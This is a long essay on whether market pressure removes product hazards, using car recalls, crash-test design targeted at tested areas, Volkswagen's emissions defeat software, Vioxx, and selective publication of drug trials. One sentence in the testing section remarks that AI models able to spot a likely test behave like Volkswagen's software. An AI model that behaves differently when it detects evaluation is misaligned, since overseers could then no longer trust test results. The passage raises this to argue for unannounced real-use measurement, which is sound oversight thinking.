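The share of recalled cars that owners take in for repair measures their response more directly. The repair is free and the owner has usually received a letter, so few known hazards are easier to act on. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports that, for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022, about 66% of the cars had been repaired once at least five quarters of data were available. The rate was around 87% for cars up to three years old.

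NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) explains that the agency calculates these rates by dividing the number of repaired cars by the number recalled, excluding exported, scrapped and stolen cars. Larger recalls count for more in the average. NHTSA can't verify the numbers that carmakers report, and it doesn't know how dangerous owners think each fault is.

Many owners never receive recall notices. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with outstanding recalls might not be receiving its letters. In older recalls, up to 30% of the unrepaired cars change owner or address each year. Federal law bars dealers from selling new cars with open recalls, but not used ones. Even among taxis and rideshare cars in 16 American cities, more than a quarter had at least one outstanding recall, according to Claims Journal's *1 in 4 Taxis, Rideshare Vehicles Have Unfixed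 Recalls* (2026).

Shortages of parts also slow repairs. By December 2016, only about 18% of the Takata inflators then due for recall had been replaced, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Automakers need to expedite Takata air bag recalls affecting 42 million cars* (2016). After NHTSA ordered carmakers to try harder, the total replaced or otherwise accounted for rose to about 50 million of 67 million by January 2021, according to NHTSA's *State of Takata Air Bag Recalls* (2021). Carmakers sent people to knock on owners' doors, and some dealers offered free towing or repairs at home. A few owners still kept driving their unrepaired cars. One person died in a 2006 Ford Ranger that was already under a "do not drive" warning, according to NHTSA.

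Low repair rates suggest that announcing a hazard isn't enough to get customers to remove it. The market also depends on someone finding the owner, supplying the part and making the repair easy. Many recall letters never reach the owner, so low rates don't mean that people are indifferent to safety.

### Safer future cars and silence about old ones

The best evidence that recalls improve cars is *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents* (Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013). The study followed 27 car brands from 1995 to 2011 and found that after larger recalls, a brand had fewer injuries and recalls in later years. Part of the improvement came from more reliable cars. The effect on reliability was stronger where a maker's models shared more parts, and weaker for brands whose quality was already high.

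Fewer recalls alone would have been ambiguous, because a company could achieve that by reporting fewer defects, but a drop in injuries is harder to fake. Some of the improvement may still be chance, since a brand tends to do better after an unusually bad year whatever it does. The study also can't separate the effect of losing customers from that of regulators and lawsuits, because all three usually occur together.

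These results are compatible with those of Mukherjee and colleagues because the two sets concern different decisions. A company designing next year's car can avoid a future recall by making the part stronger, and it will spend more on this if it expects a larger penalty. For cars already on the road, it can only choose when to announce the defect, and a larger penalty for announcing makes silence more attractive unless silence also carries a penalty. GM's engineer made the first decision in 2006 when he approved a stronger switch, and other GM staff made the second when they kept quiet about the older cars in 2012.

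A penalty for silence has to grow with the time between learning of a defect and reporting it. American law already has something like this. Prosecutors charged GM with hiding the defect from NHTSA between 2012 and 2014, not with designing a bad switch. They could do so only because they obtained internal documents showing what GM's staff knew and when. The five-day deadline for reporting a defect is easier to evade because it starts when the company decides that a safety defect exists, and the company can put off deciding. Requiring carmakers to report a defect when they first become aware of it would make evasion harder, but a company could still try to avoid becoming aware.

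Routine outside testing makes that harder. On 20 November 2026, Honda and Toyota announced recalls of about 1.6 million more vehicles with Takata inflators. These inflators contain a drying agent that the earlier, deadly ones lacked, and none had ruptured in the recalled cars. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA credited analysis and computer simulations by independent testing groups, which let the carmakers act before anyone was hurt. Drivers could not have noticed the chemical ageing inside the inflators. The testers were looking for it because the earlier inflators had killed people. Other carmakers are still testing theirs.

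## Crash and emissions tests: whether the whole car improves or only the tested part

A recall comes after a defect has reached the road, but crash tests can affect a car earlier, while engineers are designing it and buyers are comparing models. Nobody can judge crash protection on a test drive, and people who survive a crash don't know whether another car would have done better. A published rating lets buyers look up crash protection as they would the price.

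The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit funded by car insurers, has published crash ratings since 1995. Insurers save money when fewer people get hurt. The IIHS rates cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each test and gives awards to the best. Carmakers know that buyers consult the ratings and design cars with the tests in mind, according to IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011). The ratings therefore show what sellers do when buyers can see only one part of a product's safety.

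### The side of the car that nobody tested

The original IIHS test crashed 40% of a car's front into a barrier. Nearly every model eventually earned a good rating, but people still died in frontal crashes in them. About a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured their drivers involved only a front corner, as when a car clips a tree. In 2012 IIHS added the "small overlap" test, in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph. This test is harder because the barrier often misses the strong rails that normally absorb much of the impact. At first only about 10% of vehicles earned a good rating and 40% were rated poor, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

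Carmakers responded quickly. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) compared eight models before and after redesign. All the redesigns strengthened the frame around the people inside. About a third also added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways, away from it. The front of the car caved into the cabin 6 to 45 cm less than before. In three cases, though, the dummy's risk of injury went up because the maker had not adapted the belts and airbags to the way the stiffer car moved.

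By June 2016, 13 carmakers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good driver-side rating. IIHS engineers crash-tested the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three others would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The RAV4's structure caved in 13 inches further than on the driver's side, and its door opened. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

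The engineers removed the bumper covers to look for the reason and found that the RAV4 and the Rogue were visibly different on the two sides. The Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 looked symmetrical but still caved in much further on the passenger side, probably because their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side only. A buyer could not have seen this difference even by taking the front of the car apart.

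Some of the difference had innocent causes. The supports for the pedals and steering wheel brace the driver's side of any car. IIHS had also encouraged makers to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more models sooner, since many cars on the road carry only a driver.

But another pair of crashes is hard to explain this way. IIHS ran the older 40% test on the passenger side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, and both did well. Carmakers sell many of these models worldwide, and testers in right-hand-drive countries run the 40% test on the right side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and only on the left. The RAV4 therefore protected its front passenger in the 40% crash, which testers already ran on the right side, but failed to do so in the small overlap crash.

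IIHS said in 2016 that it might start rating the passenger side, and it did so in October 2017. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), and many had new passenger airbags that seemed designed for the test. Comparing these cars with the SUVs of 2016 is rough because they are different kinds of vehicle. But five of seven small SUVs also earned a good rating in a later round, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. By 2023, almost every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

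No law required this, so it is evidence that markets can remove a hazard. But RAV4 owners had not discovered the weak side themselves, and buyers could pressure Toyota over it only after IIHS had told them about it.

The same thing then happened with the back seat. In 2022 IIHS put a dummy behind the driver in the 40% test. All 13 midsize SUVs in one round gave the driver excellent protection, but only four earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Rear passenger protection falls short in most midsize SUVs*. AutoUA, citing IIHS research, reports that in cars from 2007 onward, a belted person in the back is 46% more likely to be fatally injured than one in the front. This is because makers improved the belts and airbags in the front, where the dummies sat in the frontal tests, and not because the back seat became more dangerous.

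A test also becomes less useful once nearly every car passes it. In the IIHS side test, introduced in 2003, a 3,300-pound barrier shaped like the front of an SUV hit the car at 31 mph. About one vehicle in five earned a good rating at first, and 99% did by 2019. IIHS (2019) concluded that the rating no longer helped buyers choose, although side crashes still accounted for 23% of deaths among people in passenger vehicles. Its engineers proposed using a barrier of nearly 4,200 pounds at 37 mph, for a crash with about 80% more energy. In the first results of the harder test, published in 2021, only one of 20 small SUVs earned a good rating.

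### Whether better ratings mean fewer deaths

Carmakers could in principle build cars that do better in the barrier test but no better on the road. Teoh and Lund (2011) checked this for the side test in *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, using American crashes from 2000 to 2009. For each rating, they calculated the share of drivers in left-side crashes who died, adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Every vehicle had side airbags for the head and torso, so the presence of airbags couldn't explain any difference between ratings.

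In *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, Teoh and Monfort (2023) made a similar comparison for the driver-side small overlap test, using frontal crashes from 2012 to 2020.

| Rating | Driver's risk of death in a left-side crash, compared with a poor side rating | Driver's risk of death in a frontal crash, compared with a poor small overlap rating |
|---|---|---|
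| Good | 70% lower | 12% lower |
| Acceptable | 64% lower | 11% lower |
| Marginal | 49% lower | 5% lower |

The frontal figures are smaller partly because crash records don't show how much of the car's front hit the obstacle, so Teoh and Monfort had to include all frontal crashes, many of them unlike the test. If small overlap crashes caused a quarter of the deaths, and the better cars did better only in those crashes, a 12% reduction overall would mean that deaths in small overlap crashes fell by almost half.

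That calculation attributes the whole difference to the rating, which may be too generous. Drivers weren't assigned to cars at random, and people who choose a highly rated car may drive more carefully and crash at lower speeds. A car that does well in a new test is also often a newer design with other improvements. Teoh and Lund also counted deaths per registered vehicle and got similar results, so differences in how often the cars crash don't seem to explain the advantage of good-rated cars.

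Teoh and Lund found that cars with good ratings in side crash tests had fewer deaths in other kinds of crash too. They credit stronger cabins, since the rating for structure predicted deaths better than any other part of the test. If they are right, the side test led carmakers to improve more of the car than it measured. But the same pattern would appear if the companies that earned good ratings build better cars in general or sell to more careful drivers.

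Evidence on rear passengers is weaker. *Factors associated with mortality in rear-seated adult passengers* found no link between side ratings and deaths among adults in the back seat. But only 172 of the passengers it compared were in rated vehicles, and it covered only fatal crashes, so it left out crashes that everyone survived. For drivers, careful owners and newer designs may explain some of the 70% difference, but probably not most of it.

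### Volkswagen's clean diesels

Crash ratings work partly because a safer car protects the person who buys it. Exhaust fumes mostly harm other people, and buyers don't notice how much their own car emits. A carmaker can then cheat the test without putting buyers off, as Volkswagen did by programming its diesels to run their full emissions controls only during testing.

Diesel engines produce more nitrogen oxides (NOx) than petrol engines. These gases contribute to smog, and from the 2007 model year the United States cut the permitted amount by more than 90%. Some diesel cars store the gases in a trap that takes extra fuel to clear. Others spray the exhaust with urea from a tank that the owner has to refill. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Volkswagen Emissions Scandal and the Urge for Collective Punishment* (2017) notes that Volkswagens used noticeably more fuel when the trap was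 working properly. It also quotes a trade publication's report that Volkswagen limited the Passat's use of urea so that owners wouldn't have to refill the tank as often.

American officials test emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected these tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. It turned the emission controls fully on during the test and reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The agency counted about 590,000 cars with this kind of software in the United States, including larger models that exceeded the limit by less.

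Owners saw good fuel economy and lively acceleration. When the agency accused Volkswagen in September 2015, it assured owners that the cars posed no safety hazard and that no action was needed on their part. The same announcement, CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, links the pollution to asthma attacks and early deaths, with particular risk to children, the elderly and people with lung disease. Dawid (2017), in *Inadequate Diesel Vehicle Testing Results in 38,000 Global Fatalities Annually*, describes an estimate of worldwide deaths from diesel NOx above permitted levels. The estimate covers cars and trucks from every maker, so Volkswagen's American cars can have caused only a small part of the total.

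Better information would not have made every buyer avoid these cars, because a buyer who cared only about price, performance and fuel use had reason to prefer the version built to cheat on emissions tests.

### How road tests exposed the software

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, and West Virginia University uncovered the fraud by accident. The council wanted to find out for European governments whether diesels could run cleanly on real roads, and it chose cars sold in America, where the limits were stricter. It paid the university about $69,000 for the tests, according to slides from the university's engine research centre, CAFEE (2019).

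For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues put portable measuring equipment in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5, and drove them on five routes in California. They also drove the Passat to Washington State and back. In the official laboratory test, the Jetta had emitted about half the permitted NOx and the Passat less than 40% of it. On the road, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 5 to 20 times. The BMW stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times the limit.

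A gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove cheating, since real roads have hills and traffic that the official test leaves out. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) reports that the researchers would not have been surprised by road emissions three to four times those in the laboratory. The Volkswagen results were harder to excuse because the road trips started with warm engines, which normally produce less NOx than cold ones, and because the BMW mostly met the limit on the same routes. Still, the team had tested only three cars and did not accuse Volkswagen of anything.

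Official checks had not detected Volkswagen's software. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that carmakers had to test some of their own cars after sale, while the EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. More tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the software would have recognised them too. The EPA had been catching manufacturers with such "defeat devices" since the 1970s, and in 1973 it accused Volkswagen itself.

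Volkswagen first blamed a software fault and offered a voluntary recall. California officials retested repaired cars and found their emissions still too high. California and the EPA then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesels without an explanation. In September 2015 the company admitted that the cars had a second set of engine settings intended only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

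### Who paid for the fraud

Volkswagen's shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days. Its customers reacted less strongly. American sales of Volkswagen-brand cars fell by about 5% in 2015 and 8% in 2016, and some of that drop may have come from buyers who wanted diesels, which the company had stopped selling there. Worldwide, the Volkswagen group sold more than ten million vehicles in 2016 and overtook Toyota as the largest carmaker.

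Some of the punishment fell on Volkswagen's competitors. Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2017), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, estimated that the scandal reduced US sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart by tens of thousands of cars, mainly by damaging the reputation of German cars in general. A shift away from diesels added to the losses, while customers who left Volkswagen for another German brand offset part of them. The exact number is uncertain because the estimate relies on a model of what people would have bought without the scandal.

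Buyers could not judge which of these companies deserved to share the cost of Volkswagen's fraud. The BMW had done far better than the Volkswagens in the road tests, while Daimler, which made Mercedes-Benz and Smart cars, agreed in 2020 to pay about $1.5 billion to settle American claims over its own diesel software. In Akerlof's model, buyers judge each car by the average for its kind, so honest sellers share the benefit of their honesty with other sellers. Here, Volkswagen's rivals bore part of the cost of its fraud, which weakens the market's penalty for cheating.

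Courts and regulators targeted Volkswagen more precisely. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements. It had already agreed to multibillion-dollar settlements over the cars themselves.

Competition may even have encouraged cheating. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* (2017) describes research by Kejia Hu and Sunil Chopra, who used roadside sensor readings from 288,350 vehicles in Europe between 2000 and 2012. In their model, misconduct was more likely when a car had more competitors, and more likely still when officials tightened the limit without improving monitoring. Carmakers tended to meet the limits on expensive cars, whose profits covered the cost, and on low-powered cars, whose buyers cared less about losing some acceleration.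 They failed to meet them on cars whose buyers would have minded losing power. The model infers misconduct rather than observing it, because a sensor reading can't show why a car is dirty. But this is the pattern to expect if buyers reward performance and can't see NOx.

### Different faults need different tests

The RAV4 improved only where IIHS tested it. Its passenger side was equally weak whether or not it was being tested, so a single crash on that side was enough to reveal the problem. The Volkswagens behaved differently during a test, so officials could have put every Jetta in the country on the rollers without detecting their excess emissions.

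Testers can discourage makers from improving only the tested part by testing more of the car or by choosing at random what to test. Suppose, with invented figures, that strengthening one front corner costs $50 per car and a good rating is worth $150 per car to the maker. If IIHS always tests the driver's side, the maker gains $100 per car by strengthening that side, while strengthening the other would cost another $50 and earn nothing. If IIHS still crashes only one car but picks the side at random after the model goes on sale, each strengthened corner adds a 50% chance of the good rating. That is worth $75 on average, more than the $50 cost, so the maker gains by strengthening both.

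Random testing works less well when there are many places to hide a weakness. If a tester picks one of *n* parts at random, fixing any one of them earns the maker an average of 150/*n* dollars. With ten parts that is $15, so the maker fixes none of them, whereas a fixed test would get one fixed. The tester then has to run more tests or raise the penalty for failure. IIHS has mostly added tests. It also lets carmakers submit their own passenger-side crash data for some models, which it checks with occasional audit tests, so it can rate more cars than it has time to crash.

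Choosing cars at random would not have caught Volkswagen as long as every test took place on rollers. When a product can recognise a test, the tester needs to measure it in real use without warning, and the same applies to AI models that can identify a likely test. Portable equipment comes close to this, and roadside sensors come closer because they don't alert the driver or the software. But each sensor reading covers only a moment, so a tester needs many of them to judge a car model. Someone other than the owner also has to take the measurements, because the owner may gain from the fault.

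A week after accusing Volkswagen, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it might require extra tests to look for defeat devices. The European Union later added road tests to its approval process. Road tests can show that a car emits too much but seldom why, so investigators still need the software, documents or a confession to prove intent. The West Virginia researchers later tested diesels made by Fiat Chrysler. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, reports that 2015 Jeeps emitted four to eight times the permitted NOx in urban and rural driving, and that Ram pickups reached about 25 times the limit on highways. In 2022 the company's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiracy over these models' emissions.

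## Medicines: whether a market can find harm that no single patient can see

The West Virginia researchers could tell that something was wrong from only two Volkswagens, because each car broke the emissions limit on its own. But some harm from medicines appears only when somebody compares thousands of patients. If a drug makes heart attacks more common, the extra ones look just like those that would have happened anyway.

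### Five extra heart attacks in a thousand

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 1,000 patients have a heart attack each year without a drug, and 15 in every 1,000 have one with it. The drug causes five of the 15, but nobody can tell which five. If a patient has a heart attack while taking the drug, there is a one in three chance that the drug caused it, and nobody can know even that without measuring both rates.

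The patient's doctor can't tell either. A doctor with 50 such patients would see at least one heart attack in about 39% of years if none of them took the drug, and in about 53% of years if all of them did. A heart attack is easy to notice, but hardly anyone traces it to a pill, so the manufacturer loses few customers over it.

A large trial can find the difference. Researchers assign patients to the drug or to a placebo (a dummy pill) at random, so the groups differ only by chance. With *n* thousand patients in each group for a year, they should expect about 15*n* heart attacks with the drug and 10*n* without it, a difference of 5*n*. The typical chance variation in that difference is about

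√(15*n* + 10*n*) = 5√*n*,

so the real effect is √*n* times as large as the noise. With 1,000 patients per group, the two are the same size and the trial shows little. Researchers usually want an effect about twice as large as the noise. A trial with 4,000 patients per group would find one only about half the time, and it would take about 8,000 per group to find one 80% of the time.

Harm is easier to notice when the disease is rare. If the drug caused five cases per 1,000 of a disease that otherwise affects one person in 100,000, a few cases would arouse suspicion. Thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe from 1957, caused limb defects so unusual that individual doctors in Germany and Australia traced them to the drug, but not until 1961, after thousands of children had been born with them.

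### Tylenol and the visible kind of harm

The Tylenol poisonings of September 1982 were much easier to trace. Someone had filled the capsules with cyanide, which kills quickly, and three of the seven dead were relatives who had used the same bottle. A public health nurse who visited their home counted the missing capsules and suspected the bottle. Officials warned the public within about a day.

The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled 31 million bottles at a cost of about $100 million. Tylenol's share of the American painkiller market fell from about 35% to 8%. In November the company brought Tylenol back in packages with three seals, and within a year the brand had regained most of its lost share. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American medicines, also began to require tamper-resistant packaging, so competitors had to adopt it too.

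This is about as well as market pressure can work, because customers knew which product to avoid and could see the seals when it came back. But the seals did not remove the hazard completely. In 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule, and Johnson & Johnson stopped selling the capsules over the counter. Customers also punished a product for a hazard that didn't exist. Sales of Encaprin, an aspirin capsule made by Procter & Gamble, never recovered from a poisoning hoax that same year.

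Johnson & Johnson handled a less visible fault differently. In November 2008 its subsidiary McNeil, which also makes Tylenol, learned that some Motrin painkillers might not dissolve properly, and told the FDA. The following year McNeil sent contractors into shops to buy up the Motrin, and told them to act like ordinary customers and not mention a recall. A pill that dissolves badly seems not to work very well that day, so customers had given the company little reason to do more. In April 2010, after federal inspectors found problems at a McNeil factory in Pennsylvania, the company publicly recalled 43 children's medicines.

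### Vioxx

Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) in 1999 as easier on the stomach than its competitors. Kravitz (2006), in *Author's Reply*, writes that doctors prescribed it to more than 80 million patients, and that hundreds of thousands sought it after seeing television advertisements. Vioxx brought in more than $2 billion a year from 2000 to 2003.

The VIGOR trial gave 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis either a high dose of Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen* (Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, November 2000) reported that Vioxx patients had about half as many ulcers, bleeds and other serious stomach problems. But 0.4% of them had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen patients.

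The trial had no placebo group, so the result could mean either that Vioxx caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, since naproxen, like aspirin, makes blood less likely to clot. Merck favoured the second explanation. The article also presented the result that way, reporting a relative risk of 0.2 for naproxen rather than the equivalent figure of about 5 for Vioxx. To explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent at least three-quarters of heart attacks, and aspirin prevents fewer than half.

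Bombardier and colleagues also noted that 38% of the heart attacks occurred in the 4% of patients whose history meant they should have been taking aspirin. Among the rest, the rates were 0.2% and 0.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, but these rates represented about eight heart attacks against four, too few to distinguish a doubled risk from chance. In 2005 the journal's editors announced that the article had left out three more heart attacks in the Vioxx group. The academic authors replied that these had happened after the trial's cut-off date for heart data.

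In 2001 the FDA told Merck that its promotion of Vioxx played down the heart findings, and in 2002 the agency added those findings to the label. In *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, Graham (2004), an FDA drug safety scientist, told the Senate that the new label had "absolutely no effect" on how often doctors prescribed the high dose. Doctors and patients therefore had some information about the risk for more than two years, and most did not act on it.

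Merck ran the trial that settled the question hoping to find a new use for Vioxx, which was to stop growths called polyps from returning in the bowel. It gave 2,586 patients either Vioxx or a placebo. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other clotting problems. Those rates, 15.0 and 7.8 per 1,000 patients a year, are close to the ones in the invented example. Because the comparison was with a placebo, naproxen could not explain the difference. The paper also said that the risk appeared only after 18 months, but the journal withdrew that statement in 2006 because the statistics did not support it.

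An outside safety board recommended stopping the trial, and Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004. Its shares fell by about 27% that day. Investors gave Merck a strong reason to keep quiet, as they sometimes do with carmakers, but outsiders had already seen the figures. The FDA did not force the withdrawal. Graham testified that at a meeting eight days before the withdrawal, none of the agency's senior drug officials thought Vioxx had a safety problem that needed attention.

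Estimates of the harm from Vioxx vary widely because each multiplies a measured risk by a guess about how many people took the drug and for how long. Using the risks in Merck's trials, Graham estimated 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. His own study of patients in California implied about 28,000, which he considered very conservative. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives a worldwide figure of 1.3 million heart attacks and strokes, but this seems to be calculated as if all 80 million patients took the drug for as long as the trial patients did, when many must have taken it for only a few weeks.

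Lawsuits came mostly after the withdrawal, so they punished Merck without removing the drug. They also faced the problem of tracing a common harm. On the polyp trial's figures, the chance that Vioxx caused a particular patient's clot was

(15.0 − 7.8)/15.0 = 48%,

just under the "more likely than not" that American civil courts usually require. Merck won most of the cases that reached juries. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the others, about two years' worth of Vioxx sales.

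The lawsuits brought out internal documents. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, these showed that Merck had manipulated data to play down safety results, and a published report of another Vioxx trial had omitted some participants' deaths. The report's first author said Merck had written the initial draft. In *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, company spokesman Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that Merck had acted improperly "simply false".

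Ordinary medical records could have revealed the risk sooner. Moslemzadeh and colleagues examined British records of Vioxx patients who had had a heart attack, a stroke or heart failure. In the three months beforehand, 42% had a current prescription, compared with 29% in earlier three-month periods for the same patients. This method would have found a link within two years of the drug's launch, but it may overstate the risk. Use of a new drug tends to rise over time, so prescriptions would be more common in the later period anyway. A comparison with other Vioxx users would have taken three years to find a link, and it put the overall increase in risk at only 18%.

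The researchers also knew which drug and which disease to look for. In 2001 an analyst would have had to check thousands of combinations, many of which would have looked alarming by chance. Still, such searches are better suited to finding common harms than doctors' reports of suspected side effects are. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported, and a doctor has little reason to report an elderly patient's heart attack as a side effect.

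### Trials that doctors never read about

Doctors rely on medical journals to learn what trials have found, and drug companies can influence what those journals publish. In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of 12 antidepressants with the FDA's files. Companies must give the agency the results of every trial they run to get a drug approved, so its files include trials that failed.

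| FDA's judgement | Looked positive in print | Looked negative in print | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or unclear (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have counted 48 successes, or 94%. The FDA had counted 38 successes in 74 trials, or 51%. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set did. The drugs still beat placebo on average, so the journals had exaggerated a real benefit. Patients could not have corrected this from their own experience, because many depressed people also improve on a placebo.

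Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. The share of negative trials that journals reported accurately had risen from 11% to 47%. They found no distortion for the two newest drugs. For vilazodone, however, journals had published both positive trials and none of the five negative ones.

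Another company had combined two failed trials of desvenlafaxine in a single article and changed the planned method of handling patients who dropped out, which made the result look positive. The article reported the separate failures on the fifth page of its results.

Turner and colleagues think new rules played a major part in the improvement. From 2005, leading journals refused to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, and a 2007 law required companies to register many trials and post their results. Lawsuits and bad publicity may have helped too. Enforcement of the law has been weak, with more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected when Turner and colleagues wrote.

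Heart-rhythm drugs are a deadlier example. Doctors gave them to people who had survived heart attacks because irregular heartbeats often precede sudden death. Doctors could see on a monitor that the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, and they chose drugs by that visible sign. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* describes an early trial in which nine patients on such a drug died, compared with one on placebo. The researchers did not publish it at the time. In 1989 a large government-funded trial found that two widely used drugs of this kind more than doubled the death rate, even though they suppressed the irregular beats.

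### Faults in the factory

About 90% of American prescriptions are for generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of drugs whose patents have expired. The FDA requires a generic to deliver the same active ingredient as the original in much the same way. The pharmacy usually chooses the manufacturer, and patients seldom know which company made their pills, let alone which factory.

Ranbaxy, once one of India's largest drug companies, exploited this by inventing test data. Dinesh Thakur, a manager there, discovered the fraud in 2004 and reported it to the FDA a year later. In 2008 the agency stopped imports from two of Ranbaxy's factories. The company then launched the first generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, made at other sites, and sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth within months. In 2013 its American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies and agreed to pay $500 million.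 By 2018 Ranbaxy had ceased to exist, according to Counterview (2025), but it had been bought by a rival, not driven out of business by its customers.

The problem may extend beyond one fraudulent company. In *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025) matched generics made in India with American-made ones that had the same active ingredient, dosage form and method of use. Across 2,443 matched drugs, the Indian-made ones had 54% more reports of hospitalisation, disability, death and other severe outcomes, after adjusting for the volume sold, according to a news release from the Kelley School of Business. Older generics, where price competition is strongest, accounted for the difference.

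The Indian Pharmaceutical Alliance replied that such reports don't prove that a drug caused the harm (ThePrint, *Top pharma alliance refutes ‘ill-researched’ US study*). That is true, and manufacturers, who file most of the reports, may differ in how carefully they file them. Prejudice among patients is a less likely explanation, because few know where their pills come from. John Gray, who worked on the study, points to inspections. The FDA had inspected American factories without warning but arranged foreign visits in advance, which gave managers time to hide problems. In May 2025 the agency said it would make more surprise visits abroad.

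Competition may also affect whether companies admit to faults. *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018) found that drugs with more competitors had more recalls for serious defects, which managers can hardly avoid announcing, but fewer for minor problems such as small labelling errors, where managers have more choice. If competition only made companies more or less careful, both kinds of recall should have moved in the same direction. *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry* (Roddel, 2018) reports that the study covered 939 recalls by 64 companies and that the researchers suspect generic manufacturers of underreporting minor faults. This is a plausible inference, but the data can't show which faults a company found and kept to itself.

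Patients and doctors do notice some bad generics. In 2004 James Hancey, a psychiatrist in Oregon, got a series of calls within a month from patients on a new generic antidepressant. Some said it had stopped working, and others described dizziness and sensations like electric shocks in the brain. Such symptoms are much more distinctive than a heart attack in a 70-year-old. Hancey began keeping a "no fly" list of generics he distrusted, but he couldn't easily find out who had made the pills. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, later sued the FDA for records and built a free search tool that links nearly 40,000 medicines to their factories and inspection histories. Some doctors now check it before prescribing, but it gives only indirect evidence of a drug's quality, because a factory with a bad record can still make good pills.

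Complaints have also helped to remove a drug. From 2007, patients reported headaches and returning depression on Budeprion XL, a generic version of the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL. The FDA had approved the 300 mg pill based on tests of the 150 mg version, and at first it thought the patients' depression might have returned on its own. It later paid for a study of the 300 mg pill, and in 2012 announced that the pill was not equivalent to the original.

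Another FDA failure was to let some foreign factories keep sending certain drugs to the American market after barring them for poor quality. Hwang (2025), in *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet*, counts at least 22 factories that received such exemptions over a dozen years. In November 2026 the agency said it would buy more medicines from pharmacies and wholesalers, test them and publish the results. Roy (2026), in *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*, writes that it did not say how many drugs it would test or what, beyond publication, would happen to companies that failed. Still, buying drugs this way makes it harder for a manufacturer to prepare a special batch for the test.

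### Peltzman's case against the 1962 drug law

The economist Sam Peltzman thought that markets dealt with bad drugs better than this record suggests. A 1938 law required American companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress also required them to show that it worked. Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 requirement had done patients more harm than good.

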